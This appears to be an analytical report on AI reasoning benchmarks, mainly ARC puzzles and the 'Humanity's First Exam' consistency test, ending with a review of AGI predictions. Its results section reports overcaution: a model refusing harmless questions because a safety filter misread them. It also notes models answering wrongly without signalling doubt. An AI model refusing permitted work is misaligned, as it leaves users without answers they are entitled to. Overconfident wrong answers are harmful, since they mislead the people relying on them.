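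### How much of the ARC gap was due to eyesight

Wang, Huang and colleagues argued in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (December 2025) that poor perception, rather than poor reasoning, explained most of the gap between people and models on puzzles like ARC. They split the work into two stages. First, a model described each picture in words without seeing the others, so it could not look for the rule. Then a model used the descriptions to solve the puzzle.

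On Mini-ARC, which uses small grids, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 20% when it described the pictures first. The researchers also paired two models on ACRE, in which the solver has to work out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weak open model, solved 22% of these problems alone and 34.5% using its own descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions it solved 82.5%, so better perception closed most of the gap to the 93% that GPT-4o achieved alone.

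The researchers also read the models' explanations to judge where each failure began, and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. This method favours perception as the cause because it assigns each failure to the earliest mistake, and seeing comes before reasoning. If a model misreads an example and would also have missed the rule, the failure counts only as a perception error.

The Mini-ARC results show that perception errors can hide many reasoning errors. In a sample of 50 puzzles, GPT-4o made 39 perception errors and five reasoning errors when it worked directly from pictures. When it described the pictures first, it made 24 perception errors and 13 reasoning errors. It still couldn't solve many of the puzzles it now saw correctly, and it failed about 80% of Mini-ARC overall.

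The argument also applies less well to the official ARC scores. The ARC Prize Foundation gives models the grids as text, so GPT-4o's low score there had nothing to do with reading pictures. Wang and colleagues point out that people find the puzzles much harder as rows of numbers, so the text format may put models at a disadvantage too, which is a fair objection to calling the comparison equal. But reasoning models later solved nearly all of the puzzles in the same format, so the format cannot have been the main obstacle.

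### Right answers from the wrong rule

Another drawback of text is that it offers shortcuts that a picture does not. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the task is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from text, proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit all the examples but failed on the test grid. The colour numbers are arbitrary, and a person looking at the picture never sees them.

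Such rules sometimes lead to the right answer. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 found it by listing the numbers that occurred least often and choosing the second smallest.

Beger and colleagues classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect. When o3 worked from text with Python, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The models also tended to write rules about cells, rows and numbers, while people tended to write about objects and shapes.

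The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many of the rules were probably just badly written. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they had to work from numbers.

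A model's stated rule may also differ from how it found the answer. The output grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. But when three models attempted 48 of the test grids three times each, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

Testing each puzzle on more grids also helps catch shortcuts, because a rule that works by coincidence will eventually fail. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that generates new puzzles around the same 16 ideas, with ten test grids for each puzzle. The paper tests open models on 1,600 of these puzzles, presented as text. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids, but each model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

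A model that solved 63% of the grids would solve all ten grids in 63% of the puzzles if it either applied a puzzle's rule perfectly or did not know it at all. If its successes were spread randomly over the grids, it would do so in about 1% of the puzzles. The actual result lies between the two. Models seem to have found a fully general rule for some puzzles, while for many others they had a rule that worked only on some grids or applied their rule unreliably.

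Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the test grids about finding the centre, but only 33% of those about counting and 36% of those about whether things are the same or different. Counting was hard for this model even with no picture to misread, so errors in counting mugs or circles may not be entirely visual. The models tested were mid-sized open ones, and frontier models of the same month would probably have done better.

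### Zooming, measuring and drawing

If the encoder loses detail, a model might recover it by enlarging part of the picture or measuring it with software. In the ConceptARC experiment, Python raised o3's score on pictures from 5.6% to 29.2%. The model used image-processing programs to find the grid and read its colours. A grid of flat colours is ideal for this because a program can read each cell exactly. Gemini and Claude gained less than two percentage points from the same tools, and even o3 stayed far below the 77.1% it achieved when it received the grid as numbers.

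Newer models use such tools more skilfully, but they still misread pictures. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested them on 161 questions about scientific images, with tools for running code and inspecting the image. The questions require specialist knowledge, so the test is not easy for humans, but some steps involve only simple seeing. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64% of the questions correctly on all three tries.

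More inspection did not reliably produce better answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, though Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. All the models had the tools, so the results do not measure how well the models would have done without them.

In one question, the model must find the weight of a protein from a faint spot in an image. Heavier proteins appear higher in the image, and a scale at the side gives the weights. The number 22 is printed near the spot, with an arrow pointing to it. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once, looked at it and correctly answered 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the same answer by cropping the image, increasing the contrast and calculating the spot's position on the scale.

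Grok 4.7 looked at 20 versions of the image, drew guide lines on it and answered 50 to 70. It had apparently measured the printed number and the arrow instead of the spot, which is slightly lower. Zooming in could not correct this because the model was examining the wrong object.

Drawing may help models with tasks that are hard to put into words. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the BabyVision questions so that image-generating models could answer by marking the picture, for instance by tracing the route through a maze. These models did better than expected at tracking lines and spotting small differences, but were unreliable overall.

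Pictures can also help a model check its work. Zhang and colleagues had models solve grid puzzles as text, then turned each answer into a picture and asked the model whether it matched the pattern in the examples. If it did not, the model tried again. Combined with having the model find the rule from pictures, this check raised o4-mini's score by up to 4.5 percentage points. When models checked their answers as text, the results often stayed the same or got worse.

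## Getting easy questions right every time

A model that answers an easy question correctly may fail it on the next try, or fail one that looks almost the same. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google published in November 2026, measures how often this happens. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four, and a model gets full marks for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly every time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and scored 92.4% on the stricter measure. Most other models' scores dropped much more between the two measures. People were right 90.8% of the time on single tries, but nobody has scored them on the stricter measure.

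### How Google chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues drew 500 trial questions from social-media posts showing new models making elementary mistakes, public lists of failures, and elementary reasoning exams. They sorted these questions into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, following an arrow or putting a list in order, then wrote 321 new questions, each meant to test a single skill. At least one of five models had to fail each question at least once for it to be included.

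For each original question, the team wrote four variants that required the same skill but changed the names, the order of clauses or the picture. Each variant also had to make at least one model fail, this time from a panel of seven. In one family, the original question shows words in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter in every word. The variants ask for the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of every word on a whiteboard. Finding the second consonant takes an extra step, so a model that fails only that variant isn't necessarily inconsistent.

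The team then removed unsuitable families.

| Stage | Families left |
|---|---|
| Complete families | 315 |
| At least three of four people solved the original question | 251 |
| The questions, answers and grading passed an audit | 136 |

The audit removed almost half of the families that had passed the human test. Reasons included ambiguous wording, unclear pictures, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. The team also dropped one variant from each remaining family, leaving four questions in each.

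Human testers saw only the original questions. The variants are supposed to be equally easy, but this rests on the team's own judgement.

Of the final families, 79 include pictures and 57 use only text. Kelly and colleagues also divide them into four groups: vision (51 families), mathematical and algorithmic tasks (40), spatial tasks (27), and reasoning and language (18). The mathematical and algorithmic group also includes editing strings of letters and following strict rules about wording or format.

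Each model answered every question six times, with no tools. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the answers with the reference answers.

### Measuring consistency

The usual measure of accuracy is pass@1, the chance that a single try is correct. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four tries is correct, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are. Kelly and colleagues adapted pass^4 from a 2024 test of AI agents that use tools and talk to users.

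They estimate both from the six tries on each question by considering every possible set of four. If a model got *c* of the six right, the formulas are

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n, and is zero if n is less than four.

Suppose a model gets five of its six tries right. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six. Every choice includes at least three correct answers, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 choices leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The table shows the other cases.

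| Correct tries out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These estimates are rough for a single question. A model with a true success rate of five in six would get four tries right in a row 48% of the time, not 33%. These errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of questions.

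Family pass^4 is the chance that a model answers all four versions of a question correctly on all four tries. Kelly and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the pass^4 values of the four questions. A model that gets just one of its 24 tries on a family wrong therefore scores only 33%, because the question it got wrong once has a pass^4 of 33% and the other three have a pass^4 of 100%.

Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 tries is correct. It is so easy to score highly on this measure that a model guessing with a one-in-four chance of being right each time would score 99%. Fourteen of the 18 models in the main comparison scored 100%, and none scored below 98%. Kelly and colleagues conclude from such figures that lack of ability is rarely why models fail easy tasks. Pass@4 on individual questions is better evidence for this, because the same guesser would score only 68%,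 whereas the top five models scored 97% to 98%.

### The results for 18 models

The table shows each model at the highest reasoning effort tested. The last three columns give family pass^4, first for the whole test and then for two of the four groups.

| Model | One try | All families | Mathematical and algorithmic | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
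| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% | 93.3% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% | 87.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% | 76.4% | 86.6% | 71.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
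| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 42.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% | 69.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 70.3% | 26.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
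| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Each model's score has a margin of error of about four to six percentage points either way, so the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain.

Small differences on single tries become large when a model has to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Some of that gap comes from refusals, because one refusal can ruin the score for a whole family. Opus 5.5 declined to answer on 1.6% of tries, apparently because a safety filter mistook harmless questions for dangerous ones. If every refusal and cut-off answer had counted as correct, its score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

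Consistency improved quickly during 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models in July, scored 54.2% on family pass^4, and Claude Opus 5, from the same month, scored 47.3%. Neither model was on the panels that selected the questions, but models closely related to each were, which may have lowered their scores.

Success on one test that humans find easy is also a poor predictor of success on another. Claude Fable 5.1 scored just above the human average on SimpleBench's trick questions in September, but only 30.5% on the vision families here.

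### Errors that repeat

If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success on every try, it would get 16 tries in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). Its actual score of 92.4% is higher because its errors cluster on a few questions.

Astra's three scores for individual questions also show this. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try, at least once in four tries 97.9% of the time, and on all four tries 97.5% of the time. The scores would be further apart if it often got a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Astra gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 tries. These figures are consistent with Astra failing about 11 questions on all six tries, which accounts for 66 wrong answers, and making only a few other mistakes.

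Asking Astra the same question again would therefore rarely correct an error. Weaker models are less predictable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time when given one try, and was right at least once 83.6% of the time when given four. Trying again would often produce a correct answer, but the user would have to recognise it. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed on every try, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

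Among the top 12 models, most question families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. If the model lacked a skill, the failures would be spread across the family.

Different models often fail the same question. In one family of four similar questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same one. Together, the models got that question wrong on 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 tries on the other three.

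One explanation is that some detail of that question is unusually hard for models, such as two objects that overlap in the picture. Another is that the reference answer is wrong or debatable. The question's family passed the team's audit, but no human tester attempted this variant. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the wrong answers, it flagged about 3% as possibly correct. That share is small, but a faulty question would account for a larger share of the best models' errors, because they make few others.

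The scores for reasoning and language raise the same doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all got the top score of 88.9%. A model would get this score if it always solved 16 of the 18 families and always failed at least one question in each of the other two. If the three models failed the same two families, those families may contain very effective traps or questionable answers.

### What the models got wrong

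Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 identify the causes of 1,492 wrong answers, one from each model on each question that model had failed. It attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of wrong answers to perception.

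The answer was off by only one or had a single wrong element in 40% of the cases, including 173 of the 303 counting errors. Objects that overlapped or hid one another, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of cases.

In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar riddle instead of the altered one or accepted a false premise. The smallest models also made mistakes in simple text procedures, which larger models almost never did. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

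The 73% figure mostly reflects weaker models, because the six lowest-scoring models produced about two-thirds of all wrong answers. Vision mattered less for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results by group suggest that vision families caused about half of its shortfall and spatial families about a quarter.

The models often gave wrong answers without signaling any doubt. According to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The second judge found less hedging but ranked the companies in the same order. Nobody checked how often the models hedged when they were right, so a user can't yet treat hedging as a sign of error.

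### Where extra reasoning helps

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models at different levels of reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 29 tokens of reasoning per question at low effort and 6,616 at high effort. The table shows its family pass^4 for each group of tasks.

| Group | Low effort | High effort | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and algorithmic | 55.1% | 97.5% | 42.4 |
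| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% | 20.6 |
| Spatial | 67.9% | 73.1% | 5.2 |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% | 3.1 |

To reverse a long string of letters, a model can write out each letter, reverse their order and check the result, but 29 tokens may not be enough for this. If the model has misjudged how many mugs are in a picture, writing more may only repeat the mistake, because it still relies on the same imperfect information from the image.

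The averages for all 18 models follow the same pattern. Raising effort from low to the highest level added 28.5 percentage points on questions with strict rules about wording or format and 26.0 on editing strings, but only 2.0 on interpreting arrows and pointers and 1.9 on counting objects.

However, the effect of more reasoning varied a lot between models. On the vision families, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.9% to 55.7% with more reasoning, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. There were only 51 vision families, so chance could explain part of these changes, but the small average gain clearly does not apply to every model.

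A little reasoning can also provide most of the gain. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% over all families with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. On the vision families alone, its score roughly doubled from 14.9% with no reasoning to 30.5% at low effort, then fell slightly to 29.2% at high effort.

Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing overall from its highest effort setting. It scored 86.8% at low effort, using 787 tokens per question, and 85.8% at the highest, using 9,852. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% with an average of only 204 tokens, though token comparisons between companies are rough because they count reasoning tokens differently.

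### Other tests of easy questions

ObviousBench, which Allcock released in July 2026, also measures consistency over repeated tries. Its draft web page, *Where obvious tasks still break language models*, describes it as a set of short questions that a careful person can answer directly. The tasks include counting characters, changing spellings, arithmetic, ordering items and understanding negation.

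ObviousBench marks answers with fixed-rule programs, which avoids the mistakes a model might make as a judge. It scores correctness separately from instruction following. If a question asks for only a number and the model replies with a full sentence containing the right number, the answer counts as correct in the main score but can lose marks in the instruction-following score. The draft page has placeholders where the results should be, so there are no scores to compare with Google's.

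*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected its questions from students in an AI course. The paper's examples of tasks that people find almost trivial include drawing a dog with five legs. *Humanity's First Exam* leaves out drawing tasks because text answers are easier to grade objectively.

Scores from tests that require repeated success are comparable only if the tests use the same number of tries. *The Model Says Walk*, the study of the car-wash question, also uses a strict measure that counts a question as correct only if all ten tries are right. A model with an independent 97.8% chance of being right on each try would get all ten right 80% of the time, but would get 16 out of 16 right only 70% of the time.

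Google is also looking for more questions through a three-week public contest, which offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

### How often people were right

Working without calculators, web search or copy and paste, the human testers were right 80.3% of the time across all 315 original questions. The median time per question was a minute and a half.

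People were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions in the final test. This figure is partly due to the rule that at least three of four people had to solve each question, which made a score below 75% impossible. All four people solved 86 of the questions, and three of the four solved the other 50.

On a single try, 12 of the 18 models scored higher than the average tester's 90.8%. The comparison is not exact because the models also answered the variants, but they scored about the same on those as on the original questions. Google had removed questions that people often failed and kept those that at least one earlier model got wrong. The newest models therefore beat the average tester even though the selection of questions favoured the testers.

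Most human mistakes were slips or oversights. Of the 248 wrong answers people gave to the 315 original questions, reviewers blamed 244 on the person rather than on the question or the reference answer. People also accepted false premises, as models do. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

Family pass^4 has no human baseline, because nobody asked people to answer all four versions of a question four times. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because people's errors cluster too, and a person who sees the same question again can remember the answer. The test shows that GPT-6.2 Astra makes mistakes on questions where users might reasonably expect none, but it does not show that people are more reliable.

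### The reversed order of difficulty

People and models tended to get different kinds of question wrong. On mathematical and algorithmic questions, people were right 76% of the time and the 18 models averaged 98%. On vision questions, people were right 84% of the time and the models averaged 83%. Logical deduction was the hardest skill for people, but models almost always succeeded at it. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for models.

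Kelly and colleagues measured this with a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ranges from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (exactly reversed). Across the 19 skills with at least five candidate questions, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A correlation this strong is unlikely to occur by chance, even though some skills had only a few questions.

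The human figures come from all 315 original questions, and the model figures come from the 136 that were kept. This difference does not seem to explain the result, because when the five models used to help select the questions were tested on all 315, their scores put the four broad groups in the same order.

The way Google selected the questions could produce a negative correlation by itself, so the result is weaker evidence for Moravec's paradox than it looks, even though reasoning was easier for machines and seeing was easier for people. Suppose models are good at deduction and bad at counting objects. A writer looking for questions that a model fails may need a long deduction puzzle about eight people in a queue, which people also find hard, but for counting, a photograph of seven mugs may be enough. People could then do worse on the deduction questions because the writer had to make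 them harder, even if people find short deduction puzzles easier than counting mugs.

Which tasks are harder for models also depends on how much the models reason. At low effort, five of the 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, had a higher family pass^4 on vision than on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. Astra scored 83.7% on vision and 57.2% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. At its highest effort, it used an average of 190 more tokens per question and scored 90.2% and 98.3%, respectively. These models seem naturally strong at symbolic tasks only when they have room to write out the steps.

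## What people concluded from the failures, and how their predictions fared

Some commentators have treated these failures as evidence about much more than puzzles and pictures. Their argument has three steps:

1. Frontier models fail at tasks that any child can do.
2. Models therefore lack general intelligence.
3. Warnings about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost everything) are therefore premature.

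Many people accept that the failures happened but draw neither conclusion. Others deny that models have general intelligence but still consider them dangerous. Since 2024, models have passed most of the tests the argument relied on, often sooner than the test-makers expected.

### Who has argued what

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came closest to making the whole argument. In May 2024 he wrote on X that researchers needed the first hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before working out how to control AI much smarter than people. That October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI threatens humanity was nonsense. He argued that language models lacked lasting memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world.

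Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed four fallacies behind overconfidence about AI in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). They include the beliefs that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines and that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat.

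Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, agrees about general intelligence but not about risk. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* used AI models' elementary mistakes to argue that deep learning alone would not produce general intelligence. A year later, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He argued that AI does not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, and he counts its unreliability among the dangers.

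Chollet doubted runaway superintelligence before he created the ARC puzzles. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that a mind's abilities depend on its surroundings and culture, so a machine could not become vastly more intelligent just by redesigning itself. That argument does not rely on whether models can solve simple puzzles.

In July 2026, the newsletter writer Alberto argued in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that there will be no artificial general intelligence (AGI) until models have saturated every version of ARC-AGI, and perhaps not even then. He drew no conclusion about danger. He also wrote that people reliably score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3, which exaggerates the gap between people and models, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 48%.

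Others agree that the failures happened but explain them differently. Kelly and colleagues attribute failures on easy questions mainly to inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI blamed the test's settings when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. The company was "puzzled" by the result because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

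Whether simple failures rule out general intelligence depends on how it is defined. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, one lasting failure is enough to show that a system isn't AGI. If AGI means being able to do most office work, a failure such as miscounting coffee mugs matters little.

The conclusion about superintelligence depends on a further assumption, that models will keep failing for a long time. People have made predictions about this with specific dates, so some can be checked.

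### The record of predictions

| Date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Seymour Papert of MIT: students could build a significant part of a vision system in one summer | Computers could not reliably recognise everyday objects in photographs until after 2012 |
| January 2022 | LeCun: a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the things on it | Chatbots answered such questions correctly by 2023 |
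| June 2022 | Marcus: AI will manage at most two of five named tasks by the end of 2029 | Not yet due |
| December 2024 | Chollet: o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | The released o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025 |
| Early 2026 | Chollet: a frontier model will saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% six months after the launch |
| Early 2026 | A forum contributor: no score on ARC-AGI-2 will ever exceed 95% | GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026 |
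| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize: people will remain more efficient than AI in their use of actions | Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels |
| July 2026 | Alberto: if the trend continues, models will saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year | They did so in September with the adapter; the best score without it was 81.2% in December |

Papert's plan is an early example of a prediction that a gap would close quickly, made before researchers understood how hard seeing was. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That prediction had clearly failed by 1985.

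LeCun chose the table example because he thought nobody writes down anything so obvious. The models that later answered correctly had more text and further training, and some also received pictures. His example had become well known by then too, so a correct answer to that exact question is weak evidence that a model understands how objects move.

Marcus's five tasks are following a film, following a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and translating written proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI's recent proofs in Lean suggest that the last task is well within reach. Moravec would have expected the cooking to take AI longest, because it depends on seeing and moving.

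The forum contributor made the prediction in the thread *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, after Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85%, which the contributor had not thought possible either. Any puzzles with more than one good answer would have limited scores. The prediction held, narrowly, until November. ARC Prize reported exactly 95.0% for GPT-6 in September and 95.8% for GPT-6.2, a difference of about one puzzle on a test of 120.

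ARC Prize found that its prediction about efficiency still held for brute-force methods, but frontier models tended either to fail to understand how a game worked or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people do. Its figures for Astra come from runs with the adapter, so the prediction had probably seemed correct partly because the official test limits memory.

In a Hacker News discussion started by the user intenex, other users quote Chollet's one-year forecast for ARC-AGI-3. He also said the timing would depend on how much developers targeted the test. After Astra's result, he said progress had been about twice as fast as he expected. The faster pace is less surprising if OpenAI did train Astra on similar games.

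Alberto based his forecast on the jump from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to GPT-5.6's 7.8% in three months. He also thought that reaching 50% would take a better harness (the software around the model) rather than a more intelligent model. He was only partly right. According to a scorecard that intenex quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 30% with a harness like the one OpenAI used in July, which preserved its reasoning. Astra scored 62.7% without such a harness, so the model itself had improved a great deal.

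These predictions are not a random sample, so they can't show which side forecasts better in general. On the ARC tests, the sceptics correctly predicted that the models of the time would fail each new version, but they were wrong about how long that would last.

The broader prediction that AGI needs new ideas is harder to judge. ARC Prize (2024) described its first competition as an experiment to find out whether it does. One user in the Hacker News discussion says it doesn't, because larger models that reason for longer keep solving the tests. *ARC-AGI-3*, by contrast, treats reasoning before answering as the key innovation that allowed language models to solve unfamiliar puzzles at all. They largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether reasoning before answering counts as a new idea.

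### Knowledge and exact feedback

In March 2026 ARC Prize offered a more general reason for doubt than any single failure. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate work in any field if the underlying base model knows enough about the field and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is right. Programming meets both conditions, because models are trained on a great deal of code and a computer can test whether a program works.

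The paper infers that a model's ability to reason, unlike a human's, is tied to what it knows. A company that wants to automate a new field must therefore pay to collect the knowledge and build the checks, so automation will spread first to fields where this is profitable. It concludes that even the latest models depend on human intelligence to prepare each field for them, and gives this as a key reason for saying they fall short of AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* made an earlier version of the claim in January.

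The claim would explain why a model could prove theorems but fail at a small game. Mathematics has a huge literature and its proofs can be checked exactly, while an unfamiliar game has no literature. AI's achievements later in the year also fit the claim. Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees them as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Its examples are OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

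However, the evidence in the paper is weaker than its conclusion. Success in fields that meet both conditions does not show that models must fail elsewhere. The contrast with people is also overstated. Someone who knows no chemistry cannot reason well about a chemical reaction, and by Chollet's own account, people rely on inborn assumptions about objects and space even when solving abstract puzzles. The paper's point is more convincing if it means only that people can solve simple new problems without special preparation.

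Astra's score on the hidden games is evidence against the paper if Astra had never practised on similar games, because it then learned to play dozens of them without the specific knowledge that was necessary according to the paper. If OpenAI had trained it on thousands of similar games, the score would support the paper. OpenAI has not published the training data, and ARC Prize says only that Astra represents meaningful progress towards generalisation.

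The claim could become impossible to refute, because someone could respond to every success by saying that the model must have had enough knowledge after all. To avoid this, critics would have to say in advance which tasks a model's training does not cover.

The games provide less evidence about whether models need exact feedback, because they give the player some. The level number shows when the player has succeeded, and because the rules are fixed, a model can predict what a move will do, make the move and check the prediction. Astra's success does not show that models can reason well about questions that can't be checked this way, such as Narayanan's example of whether a legal argument is good.

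The competition system that Frieder describes did not train on the test games or learn a strategy for exploring them beforehand, so it seems to provide cleaner evidence about knowledge. But it may have practised the general task before it played the hidden games. One of the two entries selected for final scoring switched after six hours to weights that had received further reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. The developers could use records of the system's own earlier runs for this training.

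Broad knowledge is not necessary for every test of this kind. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, too few to hold much knowledge of the world, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard. The model may still have trained on many similar puzzles, which is the most important kind of knowledge according to the paper.

Counting objects in pictures suggests that ARC Prize's two conditions are not always enough. Models can recognize mugs, and developers can easily give exact feedback because they can produce any number of pictures with a known number of mugs. The best models still miscount them at times. ARC Prize could reply that models were trained on too few crowded pictures, or that no developer has bothered to train models for this task.

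### What a perfect score can prove

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even saturating the test would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated this after Astra saturated it. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Intenex disagreed, arguing that a model and harness are effectively AGI if together they pass the best-known test of progress towards it.

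A reader of Alberto's essay defended ARC Prize's position by comparing the test to Karl Popper's view of science, in which an experiment can refute a theory but never prove it. In the same way, a failure shows that a model lacks some ability that people have, but a perfect score doesn't prove that it has every such ability. The reader even said that a score of 100% would be irrelevant, because developers reach such scores by preparing large collections of similar games.

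That last step goes too far. If failing a test makes general intelligence less likely, passing it must make general intelligence more likely, at least slightly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has general intelligence, and expects it to pass 90% of the time if it does and 30% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise their estimate to 43%, and a failure should lower it to about 3%.

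Now suppose that targeted training lets a model without general intelligence pass 80% of the time. A pass raises the estimate only to 22%, which is close to what the reader had in mind. But a failure also means less, lowering the estimate only to 11%, because so many models of both kinds would pass.

The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) attributed the rise in ARC scores to optimisation. Poetiq had just reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by adjusting the prompts and code around GPT-5.2. Frontier models later scored higher on hidden puzzles without such additions, so these do not explain most of the final scores, though training on similar puzzles might.

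### Being dangerous without being general

Each test that models pass also removes an example from the original argument. In March 2026, a sceptic could argue that models lacked general intelligence because they could not learn a small game, but by September that example no longer held. Models still make visual errors and occasionally fail easy questions, but these failures are a narrower basis for the argument than a general inability to deal with anything new.

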